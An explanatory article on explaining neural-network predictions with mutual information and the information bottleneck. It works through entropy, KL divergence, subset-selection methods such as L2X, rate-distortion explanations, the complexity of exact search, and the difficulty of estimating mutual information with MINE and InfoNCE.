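# Explaining neural networks with mutual information and the information bottleneck

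## What feature attribution and mutual information are

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. These parts, called features, can be the pixels or patches of an image, the words of a text, the columns of a table, or the edges of a graph. The model is usually a neural network, a function with many numerical parameters learned from examples, and nobody can tell by reading those parameters why one photograph got the label "monkey" and another did not. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an attribution as a vector, with one number per feature, that divides credit or blame for the prediction among the features.

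One family of methods measures importance with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The concept comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s.

### One photograph and one film review

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of monkeys next to a heatmap of the same scene. The heatmap explains the output of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. Pixels on the monkeys' faces score up to 3 bits each, while pixels on the tree score close to zero.

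Suppose a text classifier labels this invented review positive: "Slow first hour, but a superb and wonderful ending." An attribution gives each of the nine words a score, and most people would expect "superb" and "wonderful" to score highest.

Whether both words count as important depends on what "important" means. One definition measures how far the classifier's confidence falls when a word is deleted. Both words might then score nearly zero, because either one is enough to keep the label positive when the other is gone. Another definition measures how well someone who saw only that word could guess the label, and by that measure both words score high. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and "how much it mattered" could refer to either.

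Attribution methods can disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

Looking at a heatmap also does not show whether it is correct. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a locomotive, where the heatmap highlights the train tracks and ignores the train. The network may really rely on tracks to recognise trains, or the heatmap may be wrong, and there is no ground truth to check it against. We therefore need to define importance first. Mutual information provides a definition in which a set of features is important to the extent that knowing their values reduces uncertainty about the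 output.

### Entropy and conditional entropy

An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so less likely outcomes carry more. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries only 0.15 bits and tails carries 3.32.

Entropy is the average of this over all outcomes:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the biased coin 0.469 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) relates entropy to the storage needed to record random draws. If marbles come in four equally likely colours, recording each draw takes two binary digits. If the colours have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, shorter codes for the common colours reduce the average to 1.75 digits. This equals the entropy, and no lossless code has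 a lower average.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, explains it with a bad telephone line from Alice to Bob. In a simpler version, Alice tosses a fair coin and reports the result, X, but the line swaps heads and tails one time in ten, so Bob hears Y, which may be wrong. Before the call, Bob's uncertainty is 1 bit. If he hears "heads", he gives heads a probability of 0.9, so his remaining uncertainty is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, which is 0.469 bits. It is the same if he hears "tails", so H(X|Y) is 0.469 bits.

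### KL divergence and mutual information

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a supposed distribution Q is from a true one P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

Let P be the fair coin and let Q be the belief that it lands heads nine times in ten. The divergence of P from Q is 0.737 bits. Witten interprets this as the rate at which evidence accumulates against a wrong theory. With each toss of the fair coin, the record of tosses becomes on average 2^0.737, or about 1.67, times less likely under Q than under P. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not symmetric, so if the coin lands heads nine times in ten and the belief is that it is fair, the divergence is 0.531 bits instead.

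Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Bob started with 1 bit of uncertainty and ended with 0.469, so the call gave him 0.531 bits of information about Alice's coin. This is also the KL divergence between the true joint distribution of X and Y and the one they would have if they were independent. On Alice's line, the two matching pairs have probability 0.45 each and the two mismatched pairs 0.05 each, whereas independent coins would give all four pairs 0.25. The divergence is again 0.531 bits. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) use this second form to introduce mutual information for attribution in *Learning to Explain*.

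Mutual information is symmetric, is zero only when the two variables are independent, and cannot exceed the smaller of their two entropies. Pinkard and Waller point out that it captures any statistical dependence, whereas correlation captures only linear relationships.

In the film review example, with made-up frequencies, a classifier labels half of all reviews positive, so the label has 1 bit of uncertainty. A quarter of the reviews contain "superb", and the classifier labels all of those positive. Among the rest, one in three is positive, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the label. The average over all reviews is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, so the mutual information between the presence of "superb" and the label is 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits. A word that appears equally often in positive and negative reviews has no mutual information with the label, however common it is.

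The value 0.311 is an average over reviews. In a review that contains "superb", the word determines the label and provides 1 bit of information. In a positive review without the word, its absence is evidence for the wrong label and provides −0.585 bits. An attribution concerns one input, but mutual information is an average over many, so any attribution method that uses it needs some way to get from the average to the single input.

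Scores also do not add up across features. If two fair coins are tossed and the output is 1 when they match, each coin alone shares 0 bits with the output, but the two together share 1 bit. The words in "not bad" behave somewhat like this. If the two coins and the output are instead all copies of one another, each coin shares 1 bit with the output, and so does the pair. "Superb" and "wonderful" are closer to this case. Mutual information therefore suits sets of features better than single features, and the methods try to find a set.

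### The information bottleneck

Shannon's theory deliberately left out whether a message matters to its receiver. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a measure of relevant information, and used speech as their leading example. A transcript of spoken words has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so a code could in principle compress the recording enormously without losing a word. The established theory of lossy compression could not find such a code by itself, because it requires an engineer to supply a distortion function, a rule for how bad each error is. Choosing that rule already amounts to choosing which features matter.

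The information bottleneck defines relevance using a second variable, Y. If Y is the transcript of a sound recording X, the relevant parts of X are those that carry information about the words. If Y is the speaker's identity, other parts of the same recording become relevant. The joint statistics of X and Y determine which parts are relevant, so nobody has to list them in advance. In feature attribution, Y is the network output being explained.

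The method looks for a compressed version of X, here called Z. Z may involve chance, but its probabilities depend on X alone, so Y depends on Z only through X: for someone who already has X, Z adds nothing about Y. As a result, Z cannot share more information with Y than it shares with X, nor more than X itself shares with Y. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Among all such Z, the information bottleneck picks the one that solves

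maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)

The first part, the relevance term, rewards information about the output. The second, the compression term, penalises information kept about the input; Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, call it complexity. The number β is the penalty for each bit kept.

At β = 0 bits cost nothing, and keeping all of X is optimal. At β = 1 or above, the data-processing inequality caps the whole objective at zero, since each bit kept costs at least as much as it can earn. A Z that is constant, and so contains nothing, reaches zero. Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, accordingly restrict β to the range from 0 to 1. (Tishby and colleagues attached β to the relevance term, so in their paper β = 0 gives the empty summary and a very large β gives full detail. *Learnability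 for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) follows them, and its condition that β must exceed 1 for anything to be learned is the same fact upside down.)

Alice's telephone line is an example of the cases in between. X is the result of her fair coin flip, and Y is what Bob hears, which is wrong one time in ten. Zaidi and colleagues give the solution for such a pair, in which the best Z is another noisy copy of X that differs from X with some probability q. Their formulas give these values, in bits.

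| How often Z differs from X | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Objective at β = 0.1 | at β = 0.5 | at β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.431 | 0.031 | −0.269 |
| 5% | 0.714 | 0.416 | 0.344 | 0.059 | −0.155 |
| 25% | 0.189 | 0.119 | 0.100 | 0.024 | −0.032 |
| 50% (pure noise) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the low value of β, the best Z is an exact copy of the coin. At 0.5 it is a slightly blurred copy, and at 0.8 it keeps nothing. In this example, the switch to keeping nothing comes at β = 0.64, well below 1. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues warn that some values of β below 1 give an empty Z, and that there is no simple conversion from β to the number of bits kept. In practice, people therefore run the optimisation for many values of β and compare the results.

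Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, studied what happens when X completely determines Y, as when a classifier always assigns the same label to the same input. The objective can then never exceed (1 − β) H(Y), and a copy of the label reaches that maximum for every β between 0 and 1, so varying β does not produce different summaries. This is a bigger problem for explanation, because a copy of the label "monkey" counts as an ideal summary of the photograph but does not show where in the photograph the evidence lies.

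### Before attribution

Kolchinsky and colleagues trace the constrained form of the information bottleneck problem, maximizing relevance for a fixed number of bits, to 1975 papers by Witsenhausen and Wyner and by Ahlswede and Körner. By 1999, the bottleneck's applications included semantic clustering of English words, document classification and the study of neural codes, according to Tishby and colleagues. *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) describes how Schneidman and colleagues (2001) used it to work out which stimuli go with which responses in H1, a motion-sensitive neuron of the fly. It was applied to speech recognition in 2009, according to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023).

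The early algorithms did not scale to inputs with as many dimensions as images. From 2016 onwards, researchers instead trained neural networks with the bottleneck objective as the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Around the same time, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that ordinary training compresses a network's internal representations even without this objective. Saxe and colleagues replied that the result was particular to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's set-up. Attribution does not depend on that dispute, because an attribution method imposes the bottleneck from outside.

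### Two ways to cut down an input

An explanation needs a Z that a person can match to parts of the input, so a copy of the label is not enough. Attribution methods therefore build Z from recognisable pieces of the input, in two ways. Some keep a subset S of the features and drop the rest, so the relevance term becomes I(X_S;Y), the information that the kept values share with the output. Chen and colleagues, for example, look for the best k features of each input. Others pass the input, or one of the network's internal layers, through noise and count the bits that get through, as Schulz and colleagues did for the monkeys.

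Neither works with a relevance term alone. Witten proves that observing an extra variable can never lower mutual information, so adding the tree to the monkeys' faces, or "first" and "hour" to "superb", raises the relevance term or leaves it unchanged. The complete input therefore always maximizes the term, but it is no explanation. A limit on the information kept also fails alone, because a blank image or an empty page keeps the least.

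Subset methods and noise methods limit different things. A subset method typically caps the number of features, regardless of how much information each contains. One word from a vocabulary of 30,000 can carry almost 15 bits, while one black-or-white pixel can carry at most 1. A noise method limits the number of bits and can let a feature through in part. A limit of ten features and a limit of ten bits may therefore select different words from the same review.

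## Choosing which mutual information to maximise

The relevance term I(X_S;Y) leaves several decisions open. Y can be the model's output or the true label. All inputs can share one subset S, or each input can have its own. A method can fix the size of S or penalise each selected feature. It can also average over many inputs or optimise for a single one, in which case the quantity is no longer a mutual information. A model with three input features can show what each decision changes.

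### The switch example

Let X1, X2 and X3 be independent fair bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model's output Y copies X2 if X1 is 0 and copies X3 if X1 is 1, so X1 acts as a switch. Y is also a fair bit, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty to explain.

X1 alone provides no information about Y, because Y is a coin flip whichever way the switch points. If X2 is 1, the probability that Y is 1 rises to 0.75, because Y copies X2 half the time and otherwise copies X3, which equals X2 half the time. A coin with a 75% bias has an entropy of 0.811 bits, so X2 alone provides 0.189 bits. X1 and X2 together determine Y when the switch points to X2 and leave it a coin flip otherwise, so 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain on average. X2 and X3 together also leave 0.5 bits, because they determine Y only when they are equal.

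| Features known | Uncertainty left about Y (bits) | Information about Y (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 |
| X1 | 1 | 0 |
| X2 or X3 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| any two | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all three | 0 | 1 |

### The model's output or the true label

Suppose the true label is always X2 and the model learned the switch by mistake. The model is then right 75% of the time. X2 alone carries the full bit about the true label, and X1 and X3 carry nothing. The table above still holds for the model's output, which depends on all three features. To explain the model, including its errors, we therefore need to explain its output, since explaining the label only describes the data.

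Ordinary feature selection, which chooses the columns of a table to train a model on, looks for features that are informative about the true label. Chen and colleagues' method, L2X ("learning to explain"), selects features separately for each input and looks for those that are informative about the model's output, Y, which is drawn at random from the probabilities the model assigns to the classes. The film-review classifier they explain is about 90% accurate, so its output differs from the true label on about one review in ten. In one of their examples, the classifier labelled a scathing review of a Bollywood film as positive, and the words that point to the true label would not help explain that mistake.

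### One subset for every input or one for each

A single subset S for all inputs loses no information about Y only if I(X_S;Y) = I(X;Y). *Efficient Approximate Solutions to Mutual Information Based Global Feature Selection* (2017) gives the same condition for a prediction from X_S to match a prediction from all of X. In the switch example, only the full set of three features meets this condition, and the best fixed pair keeps half of the information about Y.

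If each input can have its own subset, two features are enough. The selector keeps X1 and X2 when the switch is 0, and X1 and X3 when it is 1, and the pair it keeps always determines Y. Chen and colleagues used a larger version in their experiments, with ten features, the first of which determines whether the label depends on features 2 to 5 or on features 6 to 9. A fixed subset would need nine features, while any single input needs only five. Their selector ranked the relevant features higher than five other attribution methods did across 10,000 test inputs.

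Choosing features by input also complicates the mutual information, because S is now random and depends on X. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) studies this when features are acquired one after another, as when a doctor orders the next test after seeing the last result. In one example, Y equals X2 if X1 is 0, and Y is 0 otherwise. The policy observes X1, then observes X2 only if X1 is 0. The observed values always determine Y, so they remove all 0.811 bits of uncertainty about it. But the policy stops at {X1} half the time and at {X1, X2} the other half, and the average mutual information between those two sets and Y is only 0.561 bits.

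The missing 0.25 bits come from the stopping rule. The mutual information between X1 and Y is an average over both values of X1, but the policy stops at X1 only when X1 is 1. Y is then certain to be 0. The information from a per-input choice is therefore not an average of entries in a table like the one above. The choice of features can itself carry information, and a selector and a predictor that train together can exploit this, as a later section explains.

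### A fixed size or a price per feature

Chen and colleagues let the user choose the size k of the subset. They use ten words for a film review and four of 49 patches for an image of a handwritten digit. A fixed k selects the same number of features whether a prediction has one obvious reason or many. The alternative is to maximise I(X_S;Y) − γ|S|, where |S| is the number of features in S and γ is a penalty for each one, so that the size can vary. INVASE, a successor to L2X, also drops the fixed size.

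The two versions can give different explanations. In the switch example, the best single feature provides 0.189 bits, the best pair 0.5 and the full set 1, so each extra feature adds more information than the one before. As a result, no value of the per-feature penalty γ produces an explanation with one or two features. The best fixed subset contains all three features when γ is below 1/3 and is empty when γ is above 1/3.

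Bingham explains the mismatch. A penalty per feature corresponds to a budget that only has to hold on average, so a policy can mix large and small sets at random. Keeping all three features two-thirds of the time and none otherwise uses two features on average and gives 0.667 bits, more than any pair. Bingham proves that the extra information allowed by the average budget, compared with the strict one, is at most the difference in information between the two neighbouring sets that a penalty can produce. It can be large when those sets are far apart, as they are here.

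### Picking features one at a time

The obvious way to look for a good subset is a greedy search. It starts with the feature that has the highest mutual information with Y, then repeatedly adds the feature that most increases the subset's mutual information with Y. *Advances in Feature Selection with Mutual Information* (2009) notes that this assumes, without guarantee, that features chosen early belong in the final set.

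Greedy selection overlooks X1 at the start, because X1 scores zero on its own. X1 adds 0.311 bits once X2 is in the set, and 0.5 bits once both X2 and X3 are. This does no harm if the user wants exactly two features, since every pair scores 0.5 bits. But with a penalty of γ = 0.2 bits per feature, the algorithm stops with an empty set, because the best first feature adds only 0.189 bits. All three features together would score 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 bits after the penalty.

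A greedy search is safe when the quantity is submodular, meaning that a feature never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. If the quantity also never falls as the set grows, greedy selection of k features achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) uses this result to place temperature sensors in a building, but also shows that mutual information is not submodular in general. Its counterexample is the earlier pair of fair coins, except that the output is 1 when the coins differ instead of when they match.

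Such cases also arise outside logic puzzles. In Bingham's example, Y is the sum of two independent bell-curve variables and some noise. Each variable alone provides 0.29 bits about Y, and the pair provides 0.79, more than twice as much. When only one variable is known, the unknown one adds noise that hides part of the known one's effect. Mutual information is submodular if the features are independent of one another once Y is known, which is the assumption behind the "naive Bayes" classifier. Words in a review or pixels in an image do not satisfy this assumption.

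A weaker guarantee still holds, and it depends on the submodularity ratio, which is the smallest ratio of what features add separately to what they add together. In the switch example, X1 and X2 add 0 and 0.189 bits separately to an empty set and 0.5 bits together, so the ratio is 0.377. The guaranteed share of the optimum therefore falls from 63% to 1 − e^(−0.377), or 31%.

Guarantees describe the worst case, and greedy selection often does much better. Bingham solved thousands of small synthetic problems exactly, with a different cost for each feature, and the greedy policy matched the best priced policy in 97% of them. He could not compute the optimum for his hospital data set of 202,971 admissions, so we don't know how close the greedy policy came to it.

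*A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (2015) gives an example where greedy selection can get stuck permanently. The output is 1 if feature A is 1 or if features B and C differ, and a fourth feature, D, is a copy of A. The algorithm selects A first, which provides 0.311 bits. After that, B, C and D each add 0 bits on their own, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing B or C over the useless copy. B and C together would add another 0.5 bits.

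### Association and use

If the switch example had a fourth feature, X4, that was an exact copy of X2 but never read by the model, X4 would also score 0.189 bits. It could replace X2 in every row of the table without changing a number. Changing X4 alone would not change Y, but mutual information measures association between a feature and the output, whether or not the model uses the feature. A later section covers the same problem in text, where some words only tend to appear alongside the words a classifier relies on.

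Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, object to L2X on these grounds. They start from a measure of causal strength that cuts the links between the chosen features and the output and records how much the output distribution changes. For image patches that do not influence one another, it simplifies to

I(X_S; Y | X_rest) = H(Y | X_rest) − H(Y | X)

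This measure is the information that the chosen features add for someone who already knows all the others. In the original switch example, X1, X2 and X3 each score 0.5 bits, so the switch gets as much credit as the features it chooses between. X4 correctly scores zero. But once X4 is present, X2 also scores zero, because anyone who knows X4 already knows X2. The features must be independent for the measure to show which ones the model uses, and copied features break that assumption, as do neighbouring patches of a photograph.

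In practice, Panda and colleagues compute a slightly different quantity that handles the copy better. They estimate the conditional probability by setting the chosen patches to zero and running the classifier on what is left. Setting X2 to zero can change the switch model's output, but setting X4 to zero never does. In this example, running the model on altered inputs distinguishes the features it uses from those only associated with its output.

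They compared their method with L2X on pairs of image classes, using post-hoc accuracy, which is how often the original model repeats its prediction when it sees only the selected features. With four patches of a handwritten 3 or 8, their method scored 95.3% and L2X scored 94.2%, with a spread between runs of 0.6 to 0.8 points. With 20% of the pixels in colour photographs of birds and trucks, the scores were 60% and 51%, but the spread for L2X was 13 points. By this test, their method does at least about as well as L2X. The test measures whether the selected features are enough for the prediction, so it does not show whether L2X had been choosing features that the classifier ignores.

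### The best subset for a single input

Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues connects the average over inputs with the choice for a single input. For an input x, the best subset of size k is

S*(x) = arg min_S E[ log₂ 1/P(Y | x_S) ]

The average E is over the outputs Y that the model gives for x, and P(Y | x_S) is the probability of Y given only the values x_S. The theorem states that a selector that picks S*(x) for every x maximises I(X_S;Y), and that every selector that achieves the maximum picks such subsets for practically all inputs.

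The features chosen in the theorem minimise the average code length, meaning the number of bits a sender needs to tell the model's output for x to a receiver who sees only x_S. A code matched to the receiver's expectations uses log₂(1/P(Y | x_S)) bits for the output Y, so the message is short when the selected features make the output obvious.

Take the input X1 = 0, X2 = 1, X3 = 0 in the switch example, for which the model outputs 1.

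| Features shown | Receiver's probability that Y = 1 | Code length (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 1 |
| X1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.75 | 0.415 |
| X3 | 0.25 | 2 |
| X1 and X2 | 1 | 0 |
| X1 and X3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| X2 and X3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 0 |

All pairs are equally good on average, but for this input the best pair is X1 and X2, the pair that the model used. Showing X3 alone is worse than showing nothing, because its value makes the wrong output more likely, so its score is negative. Mutual information can never be negative, so this single-input score is a different quantity, although averaging it over inputs gives mutual information.

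When the model is unsure, the best subset leads the receiver to the same uncertainty. Suppose the model gives an input a 90% probability of being positive. The expected code length is 0.469 bits if the subset leads the receiver to predict 90%, 1 bit if it leads to 50%, and 0.677 bits if it leads to 99%. The excess over 0.469 bits is the KL divergence of the model's distribution from the receiver's, so overconfidence also lengthens the code.

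I(X_S;Y) equals H(Y) minus the average code length, and H(Y) does not depend on the selection, so maximising mutual information means minimising the average code length. The average is lowest when the code length for each input is lowest, because the choice for one input does not restrict the choice for any other.

That last condition is strong. A selector network shares a limited number of parameters across all inputs, so it may select a poor subset for a rare input in order to do better on common ones. Chen and colleagues note that only a large enough family of selectors contains the optimum. The argument also assumes that P(Y | x_S) is known and does not depend on the rule that chose S.

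### Rate-distortion explanations

Another approach gives up mutual information and works directly on the one input. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, keep the features in S, replace the others with random values, and measure how much the classifier's score Φ changes:

D(S) = E[ ½ (Φ(x) − Φ(y))² ]

Here y is the partly randomised input. The explanation is the smallest subset of features that keeps this distortion at or below a limit ε, and the size of that subset is the rate R(ε). The names come from the theory of lossy compression. The kept features correspond to the compressed description and the change in score to the error, but the rate counts features instead of bits.

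For the input in the table above, X1 and X2 together have zero distortion, X2 alone has 0.125 and the empty set has 0.25. So R(0) is 2, R(0.125) is 1 and R(0.25) is 0. These values rank the subsets in the same order as the code lengths, but this changes when X4 is added to the model. The random replacement draws X2 without regard to the value of X4, so keeping X4 alone does not constrain the output. Its distortion is 0.25, the same as for the empty set, and only X2 gets credit. The drawback is that the model must process inputs in which X2 and X4 differ. Such inputs never occur in the data, and a real network may behave oddly on them. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) mentions extensions that use random values better adapted to the data. A copy such as X4 regains more credit as the random values get closer to what the kept features imply.

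Macdonald and colleagues gave each feature a score s between 0 and 1 instead of searching over subsets. They mixed the original value and the random value in the proportion s to 1 − s, and minimised D(s) + γ Σ s by gradient descent. To avoid sampling, they passed only the mean and variance of the randomised input through the network, layer by layer, as if the values at every layer were normally distributed.

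They compared the scores with those of seven other methods on handwritten digits and on STL-10, a set of colour photographs. Starting from a random image, they restored the original pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the distortion fell. On digits it fell fastest with their method. On photographs their method was also fastest when few pixels had been restored, but other methods did better once more were restored. The test favours their method because it uses nearly the same quantity that the method minimises.

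*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the approach to any differentiable model, with experiments on images, audio and simulated urban environments. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* formulates the same problem with a fixed number of kept features instead of a penalty for keeping them.

### The cost of exact search

A method could in principle try every subset. There are 211,876 ways to choose four patches out of 49, which is manageable. But the average review in the data set that Chen and colleagues used has 231 words, and there are about 10^17 ways to choose ten of them. A computer that scored a million subsets per second would need about 3,000 years for one review.

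Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, prove that in general the problem has no structure that a cleverer algorithm could exploit, even for a yes-or-no classifier with yes-or-no features. They call a subset δ-relevant if fixing its features, and drawing the others at random, preserves the classifier's output with probability at least δ. In the switch table, X2 is 0.75-relevant. Finding a small δ-relevant subset is the rate-distortion problem again, since for such classifiers a subset is δ-relevant exactly when its distortion is at most (1 − δ)/2.

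Wäldchen and colleagues argue that requiring δ = 1, so that the output never changes, is too strict for images. A small, specially designed patch can often change a classifier's output, so a subset that rules out every change has to cover most of the image, even when the object is small.

For any δ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant subset of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, though finding one may take very long. PP includes problems such as deciding whether more than half of all random completions give a certain output, which amounts to counting them. Finding the subset is hard in both ways, because there are too many subsets to search and checking even one requires a count.

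Random sampling largely removes the need to count. It fails only when the true probability is very close to δ, and few users care whether a subset is 0.900-relevant or 0.899-relevant. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, gives the number of random draws needed to check one subset when borderline cases do not matter. If the probability is either at least δ or at least 0.1 below it, 220 draws are enough for a check that is usually right, and repeating the check makes errors rarer.

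Finding a small relevant subset of features remains hard. Keeping all d features is valid but useless, and the result can be up to d times larger than the smallest relevant subset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1. P = NP would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists think is false. Sampling does not change this result.

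Averaging over inputs again does not avoid the difficulty. *Information-theoretic Feature Selection via Tensor Decomposition and Submodularity* (2020) notes that finding the k features with the highest joint mutual information is NP-hard and requires a reliable estimate of the joint distribution. Krause and Guestrin report that choosing the most informative subset of variables is NP^PP-complete even in simple probabilistic models where each prediction is easy.

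These are worst-case results for general classifiers, and restricted classifiers can be easier. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) replaces the smallest relevant set with a subset-minimal one, which contains no smaller relevant set, and shows that this makes the problem easier for decision trees, though still not fast. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) requires only that no single feature can be removed without losing relevance, and finds such sets in polynomial time for decision trees and several other families. These sets can still be much larger than the smallest one. General neural networks are outside these families, because a network of moderate size can reproduce any logical circuit, so the hardness proofs for circuits also apply to networks.

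## Why mutual information is hard to estimate from samples

Searching for the best subset requires a score for each candidate, and even one score is hard to compute. Mutual information is the average of a log ratio:

I(X;Y) = E[ log₂ ( p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ) ]

Here p(x,y) is the probability of seeing x and y together, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of seeing each one at all. For continuous values, these are probability densities. In the switch example we knew all of them because we made up the model and its inputs. For photographs or film reviews we only have samples, and nobody has a formula for the probability of the next one.

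A classifier gives P(Y|x) for a complete input x, but the relevance term requires P(Y|x_S), which is the classifier's output averaged over everything the rest of the input could have been. If the kept words are "superb" and "ending", the average is over all reviews with those words in those places, weighted by how often people write each one, which nobody knows.

### Counting and its limits

The simplest estimate counts how often each pair (x, y) occurs and puts the frequencies into the formula. This works for coin tosses. But in a sample of 1,000 different photographs, with 100 for each of ten labels, each photograph occurs only once, with one label. The photograph therefore determines the label in the counts, and the estimate is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The estimate would be the same if someone had assigned the labels at random and the true value were close to zero.

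Grouping similar inputs into bins helps only when the data has few dimensions. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) estimate that the number of samples must be much larger than (A/a)^K, where A is the range of each coordinate, a is the size of the finest detail in the density, and K is the total number of coordinates in X and Y. If A/a is 10, two coordinates need far more than 100 samples, and ten need far more than 10 billion. They report that traditional methods often fail above about ten dimensions. A small image of a handwritten digit, 28 by 28 pixels, has 784 dimensions.

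### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published an estimator in 2004 that replaces fixed bins with regions that adapt to the data. For each of the N sample pairs, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other pair, where two pairs are close only if they are close in both x and y. It then counts the samples within that distance in x alone, n_x, and in y alone, n_y. The estimate is approximately the average of

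log₂ ( k N / (n_x n_y) )

(The exact formula uses a smoothed version of the logarithm that corrects for small counts.)

If X and Y are independent, about n_x n_y / N samples should be close in both by chance. The method chooses the distance so that k samples are close in both, so the ratio of k to n_x n_y / N is about 1 and the estimate is about zero. If Y follows X closely, the samples close in x are mostly the same ones close in y, and both counts are small. With 10,000 samples and k = 5, counts of 20 and 20 give a ratio of 125, or about 7 bits. The counts cannot fall much below k, so even if Y is an exact copy of X, the estimate is only about log₂(10,000/5), or 11 bits.

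With many dimensions, even a sample's nearest neighbour is far away. The neighbourhood around each sample becomes so large that it blurs the dependence between X and Y, and the estimate is too low.

### Real pairs against shuffled pairs

Neural estimators skip the individual densities and learn the ratio p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) directly. MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a network T that reads a pair (x, y) and outputs a score. Each training step takes a batch of real pairs and also makes shuffled pairs, in which each x gets the y of another sample. The network's parameters then change so as to increase

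E_real[ T(x,y) ] − ln E_shuffled[ e^T(x,y) ]

Donsker and Varadhan proved that this quantity never exceeds the mutual information for any T, and equals it when T is the logarithm of the ratio. On Alice's telephone line, the ratio is 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 for a matching pair and 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 for a mismatched one, so the best scores are 0.588 and −1.609. Real pairs match nine times in ten, so the first term is 0.368. Shuffled pairs match half the time, so the average of e^T is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The result is 0.368 nats, which is the 0.531 bits we calculated earlier.

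The second term is hard to estimate when the mutual information is large. Suppose X is a random whole number from one to a million and Y is a copy of it, so they share 19.9 bits. The best e^T is a million for a matching pair and practically zero for any other. Only one in a million shuffled pairs matches on average, but those matches account for the true average of e^T, which is 1. A batch of 1,000 shuffled pairs will almost certainly contain none, so its average is close to zero, the logarithm is a large negative number, and the estimate is far too high. This is why MINE's estimates vary so much between batches.

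Belghazi and colleagues claimed that the number of samples MINE needs grows only moderately. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found an error in the proof. With the error corrected, the number of samples required grows exponentially with the range of scores the network can output.

InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in 2018, turns estimation into a recognition task. It takes a batch of K real pairs. For each x, the network scores all K values of y and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the true partner, and the estimate is

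log₂ K − average loss

The network is trained to pick the true partner of x from K candidates, and the estimate is log₂ K minus the network's loss in bits. A network that guesses at random has a loss of log₂ K, so the estimate is zero. One that always gives the true partner a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, so the estimate is log₂ K − 1. The loss cannot be negative, so the estimate cannot exceed log₂ K. With 128 candidates the limit is 7 bits, even if X and Y share 700 bits. Raising the limit by one bit requires twice as many candidates, and the network has to score every x in the batch against every y, so doubling the batch quadruples the number of pairs to score.

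### The log N limit

McAllester and Stratos proved that a similar ceiling applies to every estimator guaranteed to give a lower bound on the mutual information with high probability, say 99%, whatever the distribution of the data. With N samples, no such estimate can be larger than the order of log N.

The proof works with the KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q, which equals the mutual information when P produces real pairs and Q produces independent ones. Suppose this divergence is very large and an estimator has N samples from Q. Let Q′ be a second distribution that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. Q′ gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it, so the divergence of P from Q′ is at most log N. But N samples from Q′ have at least a one-in-four chance of containing no draw from P, in which case they can't be distinguished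 from samples from Q. An estimator that reliably avoids overestimating the divergence for Q′ therefore cannot reliably return more than log N for Q either.

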